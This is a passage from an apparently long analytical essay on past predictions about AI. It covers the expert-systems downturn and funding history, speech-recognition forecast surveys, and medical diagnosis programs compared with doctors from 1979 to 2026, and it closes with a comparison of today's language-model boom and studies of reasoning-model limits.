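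Chandrasekaran thought there might be "an AI dusk", in which the bubble shrank without bursting. In the same remarks he warned against expecting "more of the same" to solve everything. The transcript is badly garbled here and attributes to him the belief that faster hardware could be enough, which is evidently the view he was criticising.

### Cheaper computers and empty shells

The makers of Lisp machines, the computers designed for AI programming, failed first. The online history *AI winter* dates the collapse of their market to 1987, the year Lisp Machine Incorporated went bankrupt. Once general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun and Apollo ran Lisp fast enough, buyers had little reason to pay extra for a Lisp machine. Ohlander was right about the shakeout in hardware, but it was not evidence against expert systems, because they could run on the cheaper computers.

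The companies that sold expert system shells declined more slowly. According to Senator, the British firm Logica bought Carnegie Group in 1998, Inference was also bought in 1999, Teknowledge closed some time between 2007 and 2010, and IntelliCorp sold its assets in 2019. A worst case in which every start-up failed by 1989 was therefore much too pessimistic. But these companies never became large, while some sellers of relational databases, which took off in the same years, grew very large.

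Several founders tried to explain the difference at a 2018 meeting at the Computer History Museum. Brad Allen of Inference recalled that the month after the company shipped its first product, it was taking in $1 million a month. This was "an illusion", Allen said, because all the buyers were early adopters who wanted to find out what the tool could do. Once they knew, they decided it was too expensive or they could do the work themselves. Edward Feigenbaum, who helped found Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, learned that companies' research groups would buy the two firms' tools but the departments running the main computers would not. When he tried to get past the research group at Shell, the people in charge of its information systems thought he was crazy to suggest putting Lisp on their machine.

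These are reasons a good product might not sell. The founders also blamed weak management (IntelliCorp went through five chief executives) and the lack of a common standard like SQL, the language most relational databases share.

Paul Harmon, whose newsletter had covered the industry, doubted that the founders' inexperience in business explained much. Academics had started many of the companies with the most advanced tools, but people with quite different backgrounds had started the companies selling simpler tools for personal computers and mainframes, and the whole market faded at about the same time. Harmon thought there had never been much demand for large expert systems. Most of the founders in the room disagreed, but he rightly pointed out that the demand had not appeared in the following thirty years either.

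Other reasons had more to do with the method. In 1987 Feigenbaum asked the president of Fujitsu's laboratories, an AI enthusiast, what message to take back to the United States about expert systems. The president answered, "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge." That year DEC was spending $2.7 million to maintain XCON, roughly a tenth of the lower estimate of what the program saved. Lenat, who had advised Inference, said customers found the most advanced features of the company's tool so complicated that they immediately turned them off. The remaining features were not quite enough to justify the tool's cost.

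The price of expert systems is hard to separate from their ability, because most of the expense came from people writing down knowledge. Cheaper workstations made the rules less expensive to run but no easier to write.

### What happened to government funding

The usual story is that DARPA cut AI spending sharply in the late 1980s. The figures in the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), in millions of dollars, are less dramatic:

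| | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All federal AI research | 106 | 157 | 252 | 257 | 274 |
| Strategic Computing's part of this | 49 | 63 | 116 | 92 | 115 |
| DARPA's basic AI research | 22 | 34 | 41 | 44 | 36 |

Total spending never fell in these years. Strategic Computing's spending on AI fell by a fifth in 1987 but recovered the next year. DARPA's spending on basic research, which mattered most to university laboratories, fell by 18% in 1988. *AI winter* dates the cancellation of new Strategic Computing spending on AI to 1988. This is compatible with the recovery shown in the table if DARPA kept paying for existing contracts.

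DARPA's information sciences budget, which included basic AI research and other computing research, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. But in 1995 DARPA also put about $60 million into an applied programme on intelligent systems and software.

One reason for the cuts was that contractors had trouble meeting Strategic Computing's highly publicised targets. DARPA's priorities also changed. Jacob Schwartz, who had written about the limits of AI in 1986, took charge of its computing office in 1987 and thought other kinds of computing were a better investment. This was a defensible judgement about the next ten years. According to the National Research Council, the emphasis in high-performance computing moved to problems such as weather prediction and scientific visualisation.

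Ohlander's forecast about funding was the best of the five, since funding grew for at least four years, but he was too confident that it was secure. At the panel, someone asked whether DARPA might drop AI as it had dropped speech recognition in the 1970s. Ohlander believed speech recognition had lost its funding to newer interests, and he put the chances of that happening again at "nil". DARPA kept funding speech research well into the 1990s, but other AI work lost money to newer interests within a few years.

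Schank had expected disappointed companies to turn the government against AI. Brian McCune, who ran military AI projects, recalled at the Computer History Museum meeting that there was indeed a discussion in 1989 of whether to end all AI funding in Strategic Computing. By his account, given 29 years later, the programme's defenders pointed to one military logistics system, which they said had saved the Defense Department enough to pay for 25 years of AI research, and the funding continued. But neither McCune nor the National Research Council mentions complaints from company presidents, and the missed targets and new priorities seem enough to explain the cuts.

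The mood in AI was often worse than the job situation. In Desimone and Prosser (1992), an exchange on an internet discussion group, Roberto Desimone of the research institute SRI reported seeing no widespread reduction in AI staff, though he said he knew mainly the applied side. Barbara Grosz, AAAI's president from 1993 to 1995, remembered continuing concern about an AI winter. *Whither AI* (Grosz, 2005) describes the task of those years as explaining why the field still mattered while being realistic about what it could contribute. Accordingly, when AAAI advised DARPA on research in 1994, it asked its senior members for areas that could yield significant scientific gains within ten years. *A Report to ARPA on Twenty-First Century Intelligent Systems* (Grosz and Davis, 1994) sets out the results.

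So Drew McDermott was right that the very worst case was unlikely, but a milder version of it did happen.

### Where the rules went

John McDermott had expected users to keep what was useful, and many did, though they often stopped calling it AI. During the 1984 discussion, an employee of one of America's fifty largest companies said that its AI group had four people who looked for modest, useful applications. The group was already dropping the terms "AI" and "expert systems". When Schank said he wished he could check on them in two years, the employee replied that they would still be there.

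At about the same time, some people from Oracle, the database company, came to Feigenbaum's all-day tutorial on expert systems. By the afternoon coffee break, they had told him that they could put the technique inside their own product and did not need his companies. According to Senator, rule processing did become a feature of databases from Oracle and other companies. This made sense for customers because a separate expert system would have had to keep checking the database for changes. Several people may handle an airline reservation over a few days, for example, and they all find it in the database.

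Several of the old toolmakers also found a new market in "business rules". Banks and government agencies already had manuals full of procedures, such as when to refuse a loan, and they wanted software to apply them consistently. Harmon had heard that Wells Fargo had 300 people working on rules. These programs used inference engines, but nobody needed to interview an expert because the knowledge was already written down. Rules sold well enough where the knowledge acquisition bottleneck did not apply, which is some of the best evidence that the bottleneck had held expert systems back.

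The National Research Council cites a 1997 estimate that more than 12,000 stand-alone expert systems were in use, and puts the North American market at about $250 million. Annual American patents related to AI rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, partly because the rules on patenting algorithms changed. John McDermott was therefore mostly right about users. He had also assumed that satisfied users would mean continued support for AI research, but a bank that is happy with its loan software has no particular reason to support the field that invented the method.

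### How a collapse in sales became a verdict on the technology

By the early 1990s, many people regarded expert systems as a failed technology. Senator attributes this view to limitations people had come to understand, including brittleness, the lack of common sense and the cost of maintenance. Those limitations were real, so it was easy to see the companies' failures as further proof of them.

Chandrasekaran had described in 1984 how this confusion would arise. He complained that the public had reduced AI to expert systems, expert systems to rules, and rules to the programming language Lisp, until people thought they were doing AI whenever they wrote a Lisp program. He predicted that AI would be blamed for the failures of people who lacked the skill to analyse a problem. When the Lisp machine companies lost to Sun and failed, observers could follow the same chain backwards and wrongly conclude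 that Lisp had failed, and therefore expert systems, and therefore AI.

Renaming made this worse, because a struggling start-up still counted as AI, while a rule-based program that worked well inside a database did not.

Some expert systems clearly performed badly for their customers, but others did very well, which is evidence against the idea that the market collapsed because the programs could not do their work. Teknowledge was building the car-finance company GMAC a program to check dealers' accounts for fraud or mismanagement. Shortly before testing began, one dealer's bankruptcy cost GMAC $8 million. GMAC ran the unfinished program on that dealer's old accounts, and it flagged the problem in accounts from about a year before the bankruptcy. This is only one case, run after the fact and reported by one of the program's builders. But GMAC had a use for such a program, because the two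 people it had who could do this work could not keep up.

Managers and markets were not the only causes of the downturn, though some of the founders were inclined to blame them for everything. Fujitsu had money, patience and an enthusiastic president, but still found expert knowledge too hard to get. The downturn is fairly good evidence that people could not write down most expertise cheaply enough to sell it. It is not evidence about programs that acquire knowledge in other ways, but expectations for those programs fell too.

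### Neural networks, translation and Go

In his 1988 column, Brooks expected neural networks to have some successes but wrote that "they really can't be expected to solve the world's problems". That prediction is too vague to score. He claimed more definitely that researchers would have to unlock the many processes of intelligence "one by one". This now looks too pessimistic, since the same general method, training a large neural network on a great deal of data, has produced programs that write text and software, translate, and recognise images. The writer Edmund Berkeley had expected automatic stenographers and translators in 1949, and Brooks listed both as examples of hopes that had proved unwarranted. He accepts that both now exist. Still, in 1988 he expected a steady flow of useful ideas from AI over the coming decades.

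Chandrasekaran's warning about "more of the same" was sound for rule-based systems, since XCON grew to more than 10,000 rules and still only configured computers. It would have been poor advice for neural networks, which gained much of their breadth from more data, more weights and faster machines. Nobody could have known this in 1984, but one method's failure to improve with size is weak evidence about whether another will.

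The clearest forecasts about neural networks from this period are a pair of bets. In March 1995 Vladimir Vapnik, a Bell Labs mathematician who had helped to develop a rival method, bet his colleague Larry Jackel a dinner that by March 2000 nobody would have a precise mathematical explanation of why large neural networks worked as well as they did. Vapnik won. He also bet that by March 2005 nobody in their right mind would be using networks essentially like those of 1995. He expected people to abandon a method they did not understand, but he lost because banks were still using such networks to read cheques. The network that transformed image recognition in 2012 was similar in design but much larger.

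Translation had a similar history. In 1988 a group at IBM proposed to translate between French and English by using a large collection of existing translations to calculate which words tended to correspond. A reviewer for the conference where they presented this wrote that the field had recognised the statistical approach as a mistake by 1950, and added that "the crude force of computers is not science". By the mid-2000s the statistical approach had become the leading one, and Google used it when it launched its translation service in 2006. Google switched to neural networks ten years later.

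In 1997, after Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov at chess, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at the board game Go. His reasoning was sensible, because Go has far too many possible moves for Deep Blue's kind of search, and a person could beat the best programs of the time after a few months of practice. In 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, using neural networks to decide which moves were worth searching.

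In 2004, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane made a forecast based directly on the experience with expert systems. They argued that turning left across oncoming traffic involves so many factors that it was hard to imagine anyone finding the rules to reproduce what a driver does. They were probably right about the rules. But they used this argument to decide which jobs were safe from computers, and in 2010 Google announced that its experimental cars had driven 140,000 miles with a person ready to take over.

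### Speech researchers' forecasts

The best record of low expectations comes from people who worked on speech. Every six years from 1997, organisers of a speech recognition conference asked attendees to predict the year each of a list of developments would happen, or to answer "never". *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023) gives the combined results of five surveys. The table shows the median answers from the three surveys before 2012, along with what happened. A dash means the survey did not yet include the question.

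| Development | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition as accurate as the average human transcriber | 2020 | 2030 | 2035 | Reached on a standard test of telephone conversations in 2016–17 |
| Telephones that translate between two speakers | – | 2030 | 2040 | Skype had a test version in 2014, and some phones had it built in by 2024 |
| Most systems abandon hidden Markov models | – | 2040 | 2033 | By the early to mid-2020s |
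| Most systems abandon n-grams | – | 2100 | 2045 | By the early to mid-2020s |
| Airline booking by talking to a computer is the norm | 2007 | 2010 | 2022 | Not so far |
| People create most text by dictation | – | 2100 | Never | Not so far |

A *hidden Markov model* treats speech as a series of hidden states, roughly corresponding to parts of sounds, and calculates which series most likely produced the recording. An *n-gram* model estimates how likely a word is from the one or two words before it. In 2003, 41% of respondents said that most systems would never stop using hidden Markov models, and 47% said the same of n-grams. Neural networks later replaced both.

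The specialists had reason to respect these statistical methods. In the 1970s most speech researchers tried to give programs knowledge of grammar and of the speaker's likely topic. James and Janet Baker, graduate students at Carnegie Mellon, used statistics instead and soon got better results. Their program at IBM later that decade took about an hour to decode a sentence. By 1997 their company, Dragon Systems, was selling a program for personal computers that handled continuous speech with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. By 2003 statistical methods had been standard for so long that nearly half the specialists could not imagine doing without them.

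The forecasts also became more pessimistic. For the twelve developments that every survey included, the typical date was 13 years away in 1997, 17 in 2003 and 19 in 2009. The share of "never" answers rose from 17% to 28%. Researchers had watched their earlier dates pass and concluded that progress was slower than they had thought, just before neural networks began to speed it up. On transcription, the 1997 forecast was more accurate than the later ones. The 2009 survey found no connection between respondents' optimism and their years in the field.

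Whether the transcription forecast was accurate depends on how strictly one reads the question. Noisy rooms and overlapping voices are harder than the standard test, which may be why in 2021 the researchers still gave 2030 as their answer. The forecast for translating telephones was clearly too late. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had expected them in the 2000s, which was too early, but his error was smaller than that of the 2009 respondents.

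The 1997 results were so negative that the attendees agreed not to publish them, for fear of discouraging funding agencies. The results did not appear in print until 2005. If researchers in other fields also withheld negative results, the published record makes experts of the 1990s look more optimistic than they were.

The pessimists have so far been right about airline bookings and dictation. In 2009, 37% of respondents said that booking a flight by talking to a computer would never be the norm, and 56% said that people would never create most text by speaking. They have been right because most travellers found it easier to compare flights on a screen and most office workers would rather type than talk to a computer in a room full of colleagues, not because computers couldn't recognise the words.

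## Medical diagnosis by computer from 1979 to 2026

In medicine, too, programs that could do a job have often gone unused. The record there is longer because researchers have tested diagnostic programs against doctors since the 1970s, often on similar written cases.

### MYCIN against Stanford's specialists

MYCIN's builders first tested its treatment advice on blood infections. The result was hard to interpret because the judges knew which advice came from the program and disagreed among themselves about the best drugs. The builders then extended MYCIN to meningitis, an infection around the brain and spinal cord, and ran a better test. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes that test.

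A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult patients from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five Stanford infectious disease specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each chose drugs based on the same written summaries, before the laboratory had identified the organism. Including the treatment the patient actually received, each case had ten prescriptions. Eight specialists from other institutions rated them all without knowing that one prescriber was a computer.

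MYCIN's prescriptions were acceptable in 65% of these ratings, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five specialists and 30% for the student. MYCIN also covered the treatable organism in every case, while two specialists each failed to do so in one case. But the best specialist received only two fewer acceptable ratings out of 80 than MYCIN, so the trial is stronger evidence that MYCIN matched the specialists than that it outperformed them.

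The 65% partly reflects disagreement among the evaluators, so it does not mean that a third of MYCIN's advice was dangerous. In one case MYCIN and four of the evaluators chose penicillin alone. The other four wanted a second drug until the organism was known, so they marked MYCIN's choice as unacceptable. But the trial had only ten cases, and all of them were within MYCIN's field, so it could not reveal mistakes like its advice on cholera.

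### INTERNIST-1 and its successors

INTERNIST-1 had a much wider scope, covering more than 500 diseases. Its builders tested it on clinicopathological conferences, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* has printed for decades. In each one, a doctor who has not treated the patient reasons from the history and test results to a diagnosis, and a pathologist then reveals the answer.

INTERNIST-1 gave each candidate disease a score. A finding that occurs in only one disease earned that disease 80 points, while a weakly linked finding earned 4. A disease lost up to 30 points for each expected finding that the patient lacked, and up to 40 for each of the patient's findings that it could not explain. The program settled on a disease when no rival explanation of the same findings scored within 90 points. If further questions did not produce such a lead, it listed the candidates in order of score.

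*INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) tested the program on 19 of the first 42 cases from the 1969 *New England Journal of Medicine*. It excluded the other 23 because the program's knowledge base lacked at least one of the main diagnoses in each. The 19 cases contained 43 main diagnoses, and INTERNIST-1 got 25 of them right, including eight for which it ranked the correct disease first but did not reach a firm conclusion. The doctors who had treated the patients got 28 right, and the doctors who discussed the cases in the journal got 35.

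Dropping those cases was reasonable for studying how the program reasoned, but a hospital also has to diagnose patients whose diseases aren't in the knowledge base. Miller and colleagues estimated that it covered 70–75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. If INTERNIST-1 had done equally well on the covered diagnoses in the dropped cases, it would have found 41–44% of all the diagnoses, not 58%.

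INTERNIST-1's most common error was to attribute a finding to the wrong cause. In one patient, it diagnosed liver disease affecting the brain and attributed the patient's low potassium to that condition. Low potassium can help bring on the condition, so the program should have looked for a separate cause of the low potassium. The disease profile listed causes and effects without distinguishing them. Miller and colleagues concluded that INTERNIST-1 was not reliable enough for clinical use.

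By 1994, several programs of this kind were on sale. *Performance of four computer based diagnostic systems* (Berner et al., 1994) tested DXplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR (a descendant of INTERNIST-1) on 105 difficult cases that ten experts had written up from real patients. The programs found the correct diagnosis in 52–71% of cases. They suggested fewer than half of the diagnoses that the experts considered reasonable, and most of their suggestions were irrelevant. But each program also suggested about two relevant diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of, which would have been useful to a doctor who could tell the good suggestions from the bad.

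### Language models on similar cases

The first language models to attempt such cases were not obviously better. *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid* (Ríos-Hoyo, Shan and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 75 published case records from Massachusetts General Hospital, the same series that INTERNIST-1's builders had used. GPT-4 ranked the correct disease first in 22% of cases and in its top three in 42%.

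DXplain, an expert system begun in the 1980s, was still in use, and by 2024 its knowledge base had profiles of more than 2,680 diseases. *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) compared it with two of the leading language models of early 2024, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.5, on 36 difficult, unpublished cases. Each program listed 25 possible diagnoses for each case, and DXplain at least kept up with both models. With laboratory results included, the correct diagnosis was on DXplain's list in 72% of cases, on GPT-4's in 64% and on Gemini's in 58%. Without laboratory results, the figures were 56%, 42% and 39%. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the study came from the laboratory that develops DXplain.

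Newer models soon did much better. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), describes a step-by-step exercise built from 304 of the journal's cases. A doctor or program reads two or three sentences about the patient, asks questions or orders tests, and then commits to one diagnosis. A separate language model answers each request from the full case file, and makes up a plausible result if the file does not contain one. The researchers also estimated the cost of the tests.

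OpenAI's o3 model correctly diagnosed 78.6% of cases, at an average cost of $7,850 per case. Microsoft's MAI-DxO used o3 to simulate a panel of five doctors, including one who argued against the leading diagnosis and one who monitored costs. It correctly diagnosed about 80% of cases at $2,400 per case, or 85.5% at $7,184. On the newest 56 cases, 21 British and American doctors averaged 19.9%, at $2,963 per case.

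One patient had drunk hand sanitiser while in hospital for alcohol withdrawal. o3 alone treated an antibiotic as the likely cause, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong. MAI-DxO included poisons a patient might find in a hospital among the possible causes, and asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests. MYCIN could have asked that question only if its builders had thought of it in advance.

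The doctors in this comparison were at a disadvantage because they were generalists, could not look anything up, and spent about 12 minutes on each case. In October 2026 Microsoft published a new version of the study in *Science*, in which MAI-DxO scored 83%. Park (2026), for the Korean news site iNews24, reports that doctors scored 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On simulated emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors 47%. Specialists, who would normally handle the hardest of these cases, did not take part. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish whether patients would do better. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

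### Patients in an emergency department

The best evidence from 2026 comes from the same hospital. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 model with two experienced doctors on 76 randomly selected emergency patients. The model and each doctor listed up to five possible diagnoses from the patient's records as they stood at three points: the first assessment by a nurse, the examination by an emergency physician, and admission to the hospital. Two other doctors scored the lists without knowing who had written them, and could hardly ever tell which came from the model.

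| Share of patients with an exact or very close diagnosis listed | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessment | 67% | 55% | 50% |
| Emergency physician's examination | 72% | 62% | 53% |
| Admission to hospital | 82% | 79% | 70% |

The gap was largest at the first assessment, when the records contained the least information. At that stage, o1 was right about 51 patients and the better doctor was right about 42.

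Nobody had tidied these records into a teaching case, so a common objection to earlier studies doesn't apply. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, called this the big conclusion in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). But both doctors specialized in internal medicine, not emergency medicine, and neither they nor o1 could see or hear the patient. The study measured the quality of the model's second opinions, which played no part in treatment. By the time the study came out, OpenAI had replaced o1 with stronger models.

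### Why the scores do not form one curve

It is tempting to plot these results against the year and draw a line through them:

| Study | Program | What counted as success | Program's score | Doctors' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, 1979 | MYCIN | An outside specialist accepted the treatment | 65% | 55.5% |
| Miller and colleagues, 1982 | INTERNIST-1 | Correct disease named or ranked first | 58% | 65% (treating doctors), 81% (discussants) |
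| Berner and colleagues, 1994 | Four programs | Correct disease on the program's list | 52–71% | – |
| Ríos-Hoyo and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4 | Correct disease ranked first | 22% | – |
| Feldman and colleagues, 2025 | DXplain | Correct disease in a list of 25 | 72% | – |
| Nori and colleagues, 2025 | MAI-DxO | One final diagnosis, after choosing the tests | 85.5% | 19.9% |
| Brodeur and colleagues, 2026 | o1 | Exact or very close diagnosis in a list of five, at first assessment | 67% | 55%, 50% |

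The doctors' column shows why the line would mean very little. On cases from the same journal, the doctors' score falls from at least 65% in 1982 to 20% in 2025 because the comparison group changed, not because doctors knew less medicine. The 1982 group consisted of the hospital's own doctors, who had treated the patients, and experts who could prepare. The 2025 group consisted of generalists working alone from a few sentences. Similar changes could account for much of the movement in the programs' scores.

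Another difference is whether the program has to give one answer or a list. On 143 of the journal's cases, o1-preview, an early version of o1, put the correct diagnosis first 52% of the time and had it somewhere on its list 78% of the time. The same output scored 98% when very close or potentially helpful answers also counted. Similarly, GPT-4 scored 22%, but in an earlier study of 70 of the journal's cases, it listed an exact or very close diagnosis 73% of the time.

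The same model can score differently on the same cases. Feldman and colleagues found that GPT-4 listed the correct disease in its top five in 36% of their 36 cases. They cite another researcher who gave GPT-4 those cases and found the correct disease in its top six 61% of the time. They consider the two studies consistent because GPT-4's full list of 25 contained the answer in 64% of cases. I am less sure, since one extra place on the list seems unlikely to explain the gap. The wording of the request may have mattered.

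The older programs also had more human help than the language models, which received the case text as written. A user of INTERNIST-1 had to describe the patient with a fixed vocabulary of about 3,550 terms. In one published example, the user entered 65 findings before the program's first question. For the DXplain study, six physicians marked the findings in the case descriptions, and two members of the DXplain team translated them into the program's terms. Deciding what counts as a finding is part of diagnosis, so DXplain's 72% partly reflects their work.

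A different possible advantage for language models is that they may have read the answers during training. The unpublished cases and the emergency records avoid this problem. For the journal's cases, Brodeur and colleagues found that o1-preview scored 79.8% on those from before its training data ended and 73.5% on later ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but the percentages imply that there were only 34 later cases, too few to rule out some effect. Nori and colleagues made a similar check and found that MAI-DxO did about as well on the newest cases, most of which were published after the models' training data ended.

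Comparisons within a single study are more reliable. On the same 70 cases, GPT-4 listed an exact or very close diagnosis in 73% and o1-preview in 89%, so language models clearly improved. It is much harder to say how much diagnostic programs improved between 1979 and 1994.

### What kept MYCIN out of clinics

MYCIN never went into routine use, despite its 1979 result. Yu and colleagues had warned that they had not settled whether physicians would accept it, what it would cost, how it would affect patients or what legal issues it would raise. Some of these obstacles have changed more than others since then.

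Entering the data was a large obstacle to computer diagnosis. Hospitals in the 1970s kept their records on paper, so a physician had to sit at a terminal and type answers to a long series of questions, even though many of the answers were already in the patient's folder. A consultation could take half an hour. This obstacle has mostly gone wherever hospitals keep electronic notes, because a language model can read them. *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (Kim, 2026) describes a Nairobi clinic where medical workers used an AI tool to check their work from the notes they had taken. Early results from Feldman and colleagues suggest that a language model could also enter the findings into the diagnostic program DXplain. The notes still leave out anything nobody writes down, such as how distressed a patient sounds.

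Somebody also had to keep MYCIN up to date. For one meningitis case, the recommended drug combination had appeared only in recent issues of specialist journals, and MYCIN could recommend it because its builders had added it. Without such updates, the program would have slowly become worse than a physician who read the journals. DXplain's developers have updated their program by hand for four decades, and it still has gaps. It missed one of the 36 diagnoses because the disease's profile lacked a relevant blood protein, and another because it counted three weeks of pain too heavily against the correct disease.

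Developers can update a language model without writing a profile for each disease, so each fact takes much less work to maintain. But a supplier may replace a model after a hospital has tested it, and the same model may give different answers to the same question. Much of the work has moved from entering knowledge to checking that each new version is still safe.

Assigning responsibility for mistakes remains difficult. Usually, the proposal is that the program advises and a physician decides, so the physician is responsible. This works well only if physicians notice when the program is wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested this with 46 physicians, who each answered 16 questions about skin conditions with a model's help, without being warned that some of its answers or citations were incorrect. The help improved their accuracy overall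 but also led them to rely on the model when they should not have. Physicians are then legally responsible for errors that the arrangement makes harder for them to notice.

The fourth obstacle was, and still is, that diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's work. Brodeur and colleagues note that emergency decisions are often about whom to treat first, whether to admit a patient and what to do immediately. Language models can now help with some of this, though the evidence is mixed. On five written cases about what to do next, o1-preview's median score was 89%, compared with 34% for doctors using conventional resources. But The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) argues that doctors are still better at weighing treatment options.

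Models may also recommend too many tests and referrals. Peter Brodeur said in eWeek's *OpenAI's o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* that a model could get the diagnosis right and still suggest unnecessary tests that might harm the patient. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) reports that, in 200 cases, the tests and referrals that models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as the physicians' choices. Microsoft's system kept costs down, but its designers had assigned one member of the panel to control them. Excessive testing and referral therefore looks more like a fault that designers can correct than a limit on what models can do.

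### Forecasting ability and forecasting use

One experiment measured how well GPT-4 diagnosed alone and how much it helped doctors, using the same six cases. The cases came from the 1994 collection, which its owners had never released publicly, so no model could have memorised them. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. Doctors with conventional resources had 74%, and doctors who could also consult GPT-4 had 76%, only two points more.

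A simple calculation shows how both things can be true. Suppose doctors adopt the program's answer on a fraction *r* of cases, chosen at random, and keep their own answer on the rest. Their expected score is:

74(1 − r) + 92r = 74 + 18r

A score of 76 corresponds to an *r* of about one ninth. This is only an illustration, because the experiment did not measure *r* and real doctors do not choose at random. If *r* stayed at one ninth, raising the program's score from 92% to 100% would add less than one point to the doctors' score. Keeping the program at 92% and raising *r* to a half would add seven points. Doctors would gain more than the formula predicts if they could recognise which of the program's answers were right, and would lose points if they accepted mostly its mistakes.

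By 1979, MYCIN had chosen drugs for meningitis as well as specialists did in a trial, so a mid-1970s prediction that a program would soon do this would have been right. The same trial would have seemed to support a prediction that hospitals would be using such programs ten years later, but that prediction would have been wrong. Hospitals did not use MYCIN on their wards, but this was never evidence that it gave bad advice.

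A good score on written cases is weaker evidence of how a model will perform with patients than the number of studies suggests. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) cites a review that found 4,609 studies of language models in clinical medicine between January 2022 and September 2025. Only 1,048 used data from real patients, and 19 were prospective randomised trials.

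## Using the record to judge present claims about AI's limits

Predictions about language models differ as widely as those about expert systems did, and people on both sides cite the 1980s. How useful that record is to them depends on how similar the two booms are.

### The two booms

Senator compared them and found the present one far bigger:

| | Expert systems | Language models |
|---|---|---|
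| Papers naming the technology in their titles at the AAAI conference | 8 in 1980 | 264 in 2025 |
| Annual investment | About $1 billion in 1985 | Over $252 billion in 2024, for all corporate AI |
| Specialised hardware | Lisp machines, made in small numbers | Chips from some of the world's richest companies, such as Nvidia |

The two booms are most alike inside companies. Senator cites estimates that 78% of organisations use AI for something, but that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots are failing. The British survey of the 1980s similarly found many expert system teams but few working systems. Rule processing became a feature of other software, and Senator expects, or at least hopes, that language models will settle into a similar role as enthusiasm slowly fades. The alternatives are a crash like the one after expert systems, or what Senator calls an "explosion", in which a technology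 meets expectations and transforms the world, as the internet did.

Senator deliberately leaves aside whether language models can reason or will stop making things up, so the comparison is about money and research fashions. A collapse in either would be poor evidence of a limit on what AI can do, just as the failure of the Lisp machine companies was.

The comparison with today's AI is much weaker for the causes of the old programs' trouble. Expert systems got their knowledge through interviews, which were the main cost. In a 2018 lecture quoted in a book extract in Fortune (2026), the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that a system that learns from text ends up with a lot of linguistic knowledge, "but it wasn't put in by people". The drawback is that nobody has checked this knowledge, and it is hard to inspect.

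Language models are also broad. A company that wanted expert systems for ten jobs had to build ten knowledge bases, while one language model can attempt all ten jobs from the start. This is partly why language models sell so much more. The expert systems market probably never passed a few hundred million dollars a year, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue was running at $100 billion a year by July 2026 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Sales don't prove ability, but curious early adopters like those who bought Inference's first product are unlikely to account for this much revenue.

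Finally, a faster computer ran an expert system's rules more quickly but added nothing to them, whereas language models get measurably better with more computing. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) let the company's Gemini 4 Carbon model reason for longer about simple mathematical and symbolic questions. The share of question groups it answered without a mistake rose from 55% to nearly 98%. The supply of computing is growing too. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

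Anyone who argues that language models will stall as expert systems did has to say which of the old causes still applies. The work of writing rules is no longer an obstacle, but the difficulty of fitting a program into people's jobs may well be.

### Puzzles that reasoning models could not finish

The best-known claim of recent years about a ceiling on AI came from Apple in June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their reasoning at length before they answer. They used four puzzles whose difficulty they could increase gradually. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks need 7 moves, eight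 need 255 and ten need 1,023.

The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size, which for the Tower of Hanoi was around eight disks. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to write out less of their reasoning, although they were well short of their output limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

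That conclusion covers a whole method, but the evidence came from a handful of models from early 2025. Shojaee and colleagues acknowledged that their puzzles test a narrow slice of reasoning, and they did not identify a mechanism that would make the collapse permanent. They did suggest why the models were so bad at another puzzle, River Crossing, in which pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Large versions are probably rare on the web, so the models may hardly have seen any in training. If so, more examples could fix the problem.

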